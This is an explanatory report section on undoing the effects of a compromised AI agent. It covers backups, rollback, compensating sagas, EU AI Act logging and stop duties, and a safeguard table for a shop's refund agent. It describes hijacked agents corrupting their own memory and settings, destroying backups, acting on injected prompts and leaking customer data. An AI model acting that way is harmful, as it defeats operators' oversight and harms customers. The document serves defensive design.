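Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes reverting what an agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. It identifies rollback as the capability researchers have developed least. Much of the work *AgentRewind* (2026) reviews is meant to help an agent recover from its own mistakes, for instance while browsing the web, rather than from an attack.

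*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from an attacker. In its attacks, a hijacked agent uses its own permissions to corrupt the memory, instructions or settings that govern its later behaviour. Such attacks are hard to handle with a check in the execution path. The file controls that blocked all six tested ways of changing a memory file also blocked the agent's legitimate updates. The only detector that caught all 55 attacks also flagged 58 of 60 normal runs.

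Backups worked better, restoring the corrupted files byte for byte in all eight attacks tested, as long as the agent could not reach the backup storage. When the agent could reach it, an attack that also destroyed the backups left nothing to restore. Someone still has to choose a backup made before the compromise, which requires a reliable record to determine when the compromise happened.

Restoring a backup also removes legitimate work done since. *EvoUndo* (2026) measures this in 300 tasks that required undoing one change to an agent's software while keeping a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot always failed because the snapshot predated the valid change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both affected the same part. Both kinds of restore took less than a tenth of a millisecond,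 so the lost work mattered more than the time taken.

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in ordinary files and databases. Merging the old version of a file with a colleague's later edits preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have looked perfect in a simple comparison.

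An operator can sometimes recover lost work by replaying it. *Ancora* (2025), a recovery system for ordinary web applications, took between about 1 and 46 seconds to roll back and replay 1,000 legitimate database operations, depending on the application. For an agent, the replay would need a record that separates legitimate operations from the attacker's, which a monitor's log could also provide. The operator should also copy the compromised machine before restoring it, because restoring it can wipe the evidence.

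An agent's memory is harder to clean selectively. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of attempts to repair poisoned memory passed the test for removing the malicious content, but only 62.5% preserved the harmless memories and 56.1% did both. *ElephantAgent* (2026) instead returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint. In all ten trials of one prompt injection, a language model identified the step where the malicious text had entered, and the system restored the checkpoint before it. Verifying and maintaining the agent's state took 40 milliseconds. The system did not protect files in the agent's workspace, so a malicious file could remain there and the restored agent could read it again.

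### Reversing refunds and the limits of undoing

Restoring a snapshot of the shop's server won't reverse a refund. Engineers handle effects like this with compensating actions, an approach from database research known as the saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long task into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes its side effects. The shop could pair a $40 refund with a new $40 charge, and closing a ticket with reopening it.

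To charge the right customer, the shop needs the reference of the original payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find such details, since the model may invent them. After a compromise, the model may also supply a reference the attacker chose, so the shop should take it from the payment ledger instead. Staff or a separate program should then make the charge, because an agent that could charge customers itself would be more dangerous than one that could only refund them.

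Compensation can fail, for instance if the accomplice has cancelled the card. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the consequences aren't necessarily bounded just because a refund or delete operation exists. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore has operators classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last group.

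Disclosure belongs in that last group. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The operator must have a full record of the earlier state, the operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the agent emails a customer's details to a stranger, the third condition fails as soon as the email is delivered. The shop can delete its own copy, ask the recipient to do the same, and change a leaked password so that it no longer works, but it can't remove the customer's home address from the stranger's inbox.

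Such actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in their least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and only 75 matched when one author reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance. In 67 of the 73 mismatches, the review rated the tool less reversible than the draft had, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are.

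### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for keeping records and for being able to interrupt a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 12 does not specify who must write the logs or whether the system may be able to alter them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised.

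The European Commission's *Article 14* text sets out the second duty. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For a refund agent, a safe state would mean that no payment is left half recorded. This duty is separate from the logging duty in Article 12, so meeting one does not satisfy the other.

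Neither article generally requires approval before each action, although oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This amounts to an in-path check, though the law allows exemptions for policing and border control.

Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, even before an investigation is complete.

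None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

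The shop's agent would probably never count as high-risk, so the shop would have to choose its safeguards on their merits. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples place even customer support for credit applications outside the high-risk category, as long as the system doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness.

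### Choosing safeguards for the support agent

An action needs a check before it runs if the shop cannot undo it and a rule can recognise misuse. Later review suits actions that the shop can correct, or whose misuse shows only in a pattern of several actions. The table assumes that the gateway holds the only payment key and that staff compare the gateway's log with the payment ledger every day, in case a refund has bypassed the gateway.

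| Action | Can the shop undo it? | How visible is misuse? | Safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a ticket as resolved | Yes, by reopening it | High, because the customer will complain | Later review | Waiting for approval would cost more than the mistake |
| Look up an account | Nothing to undo while the data stays inside the shop | High, if the customer has no open ticket | Both | A rule can refuse accounts without a ticket, and review can find odd patterns among the rest |
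| Refund a duplicate charge of up to $50 | Usually, by charging again | High, because the ledger lists the charges | In-path check | The gateway can confirm the duplicate before paying |
| Refund up to $50 for damaged goods | Usually, by charging again | Low for one refund, higher for several | Both | An hourly cap limits the loss, and review can find repeated recipients |
| Refund more than $50 | Perhaps not, if the recipient has moved the money | Depends on the reason given | In-path check | The possible loss is larger, and staff can examine each request |
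| Email account details | No | High, if the recipient is not the account holder | In-path check | The gateway can compare the addresses, and an alert cannot recall the email |
| Email general advice | Partly, by sending a correction | Low, because false advice can look routine | Later review | No simple rule recognises false advice, and a correction may still arrive in time |
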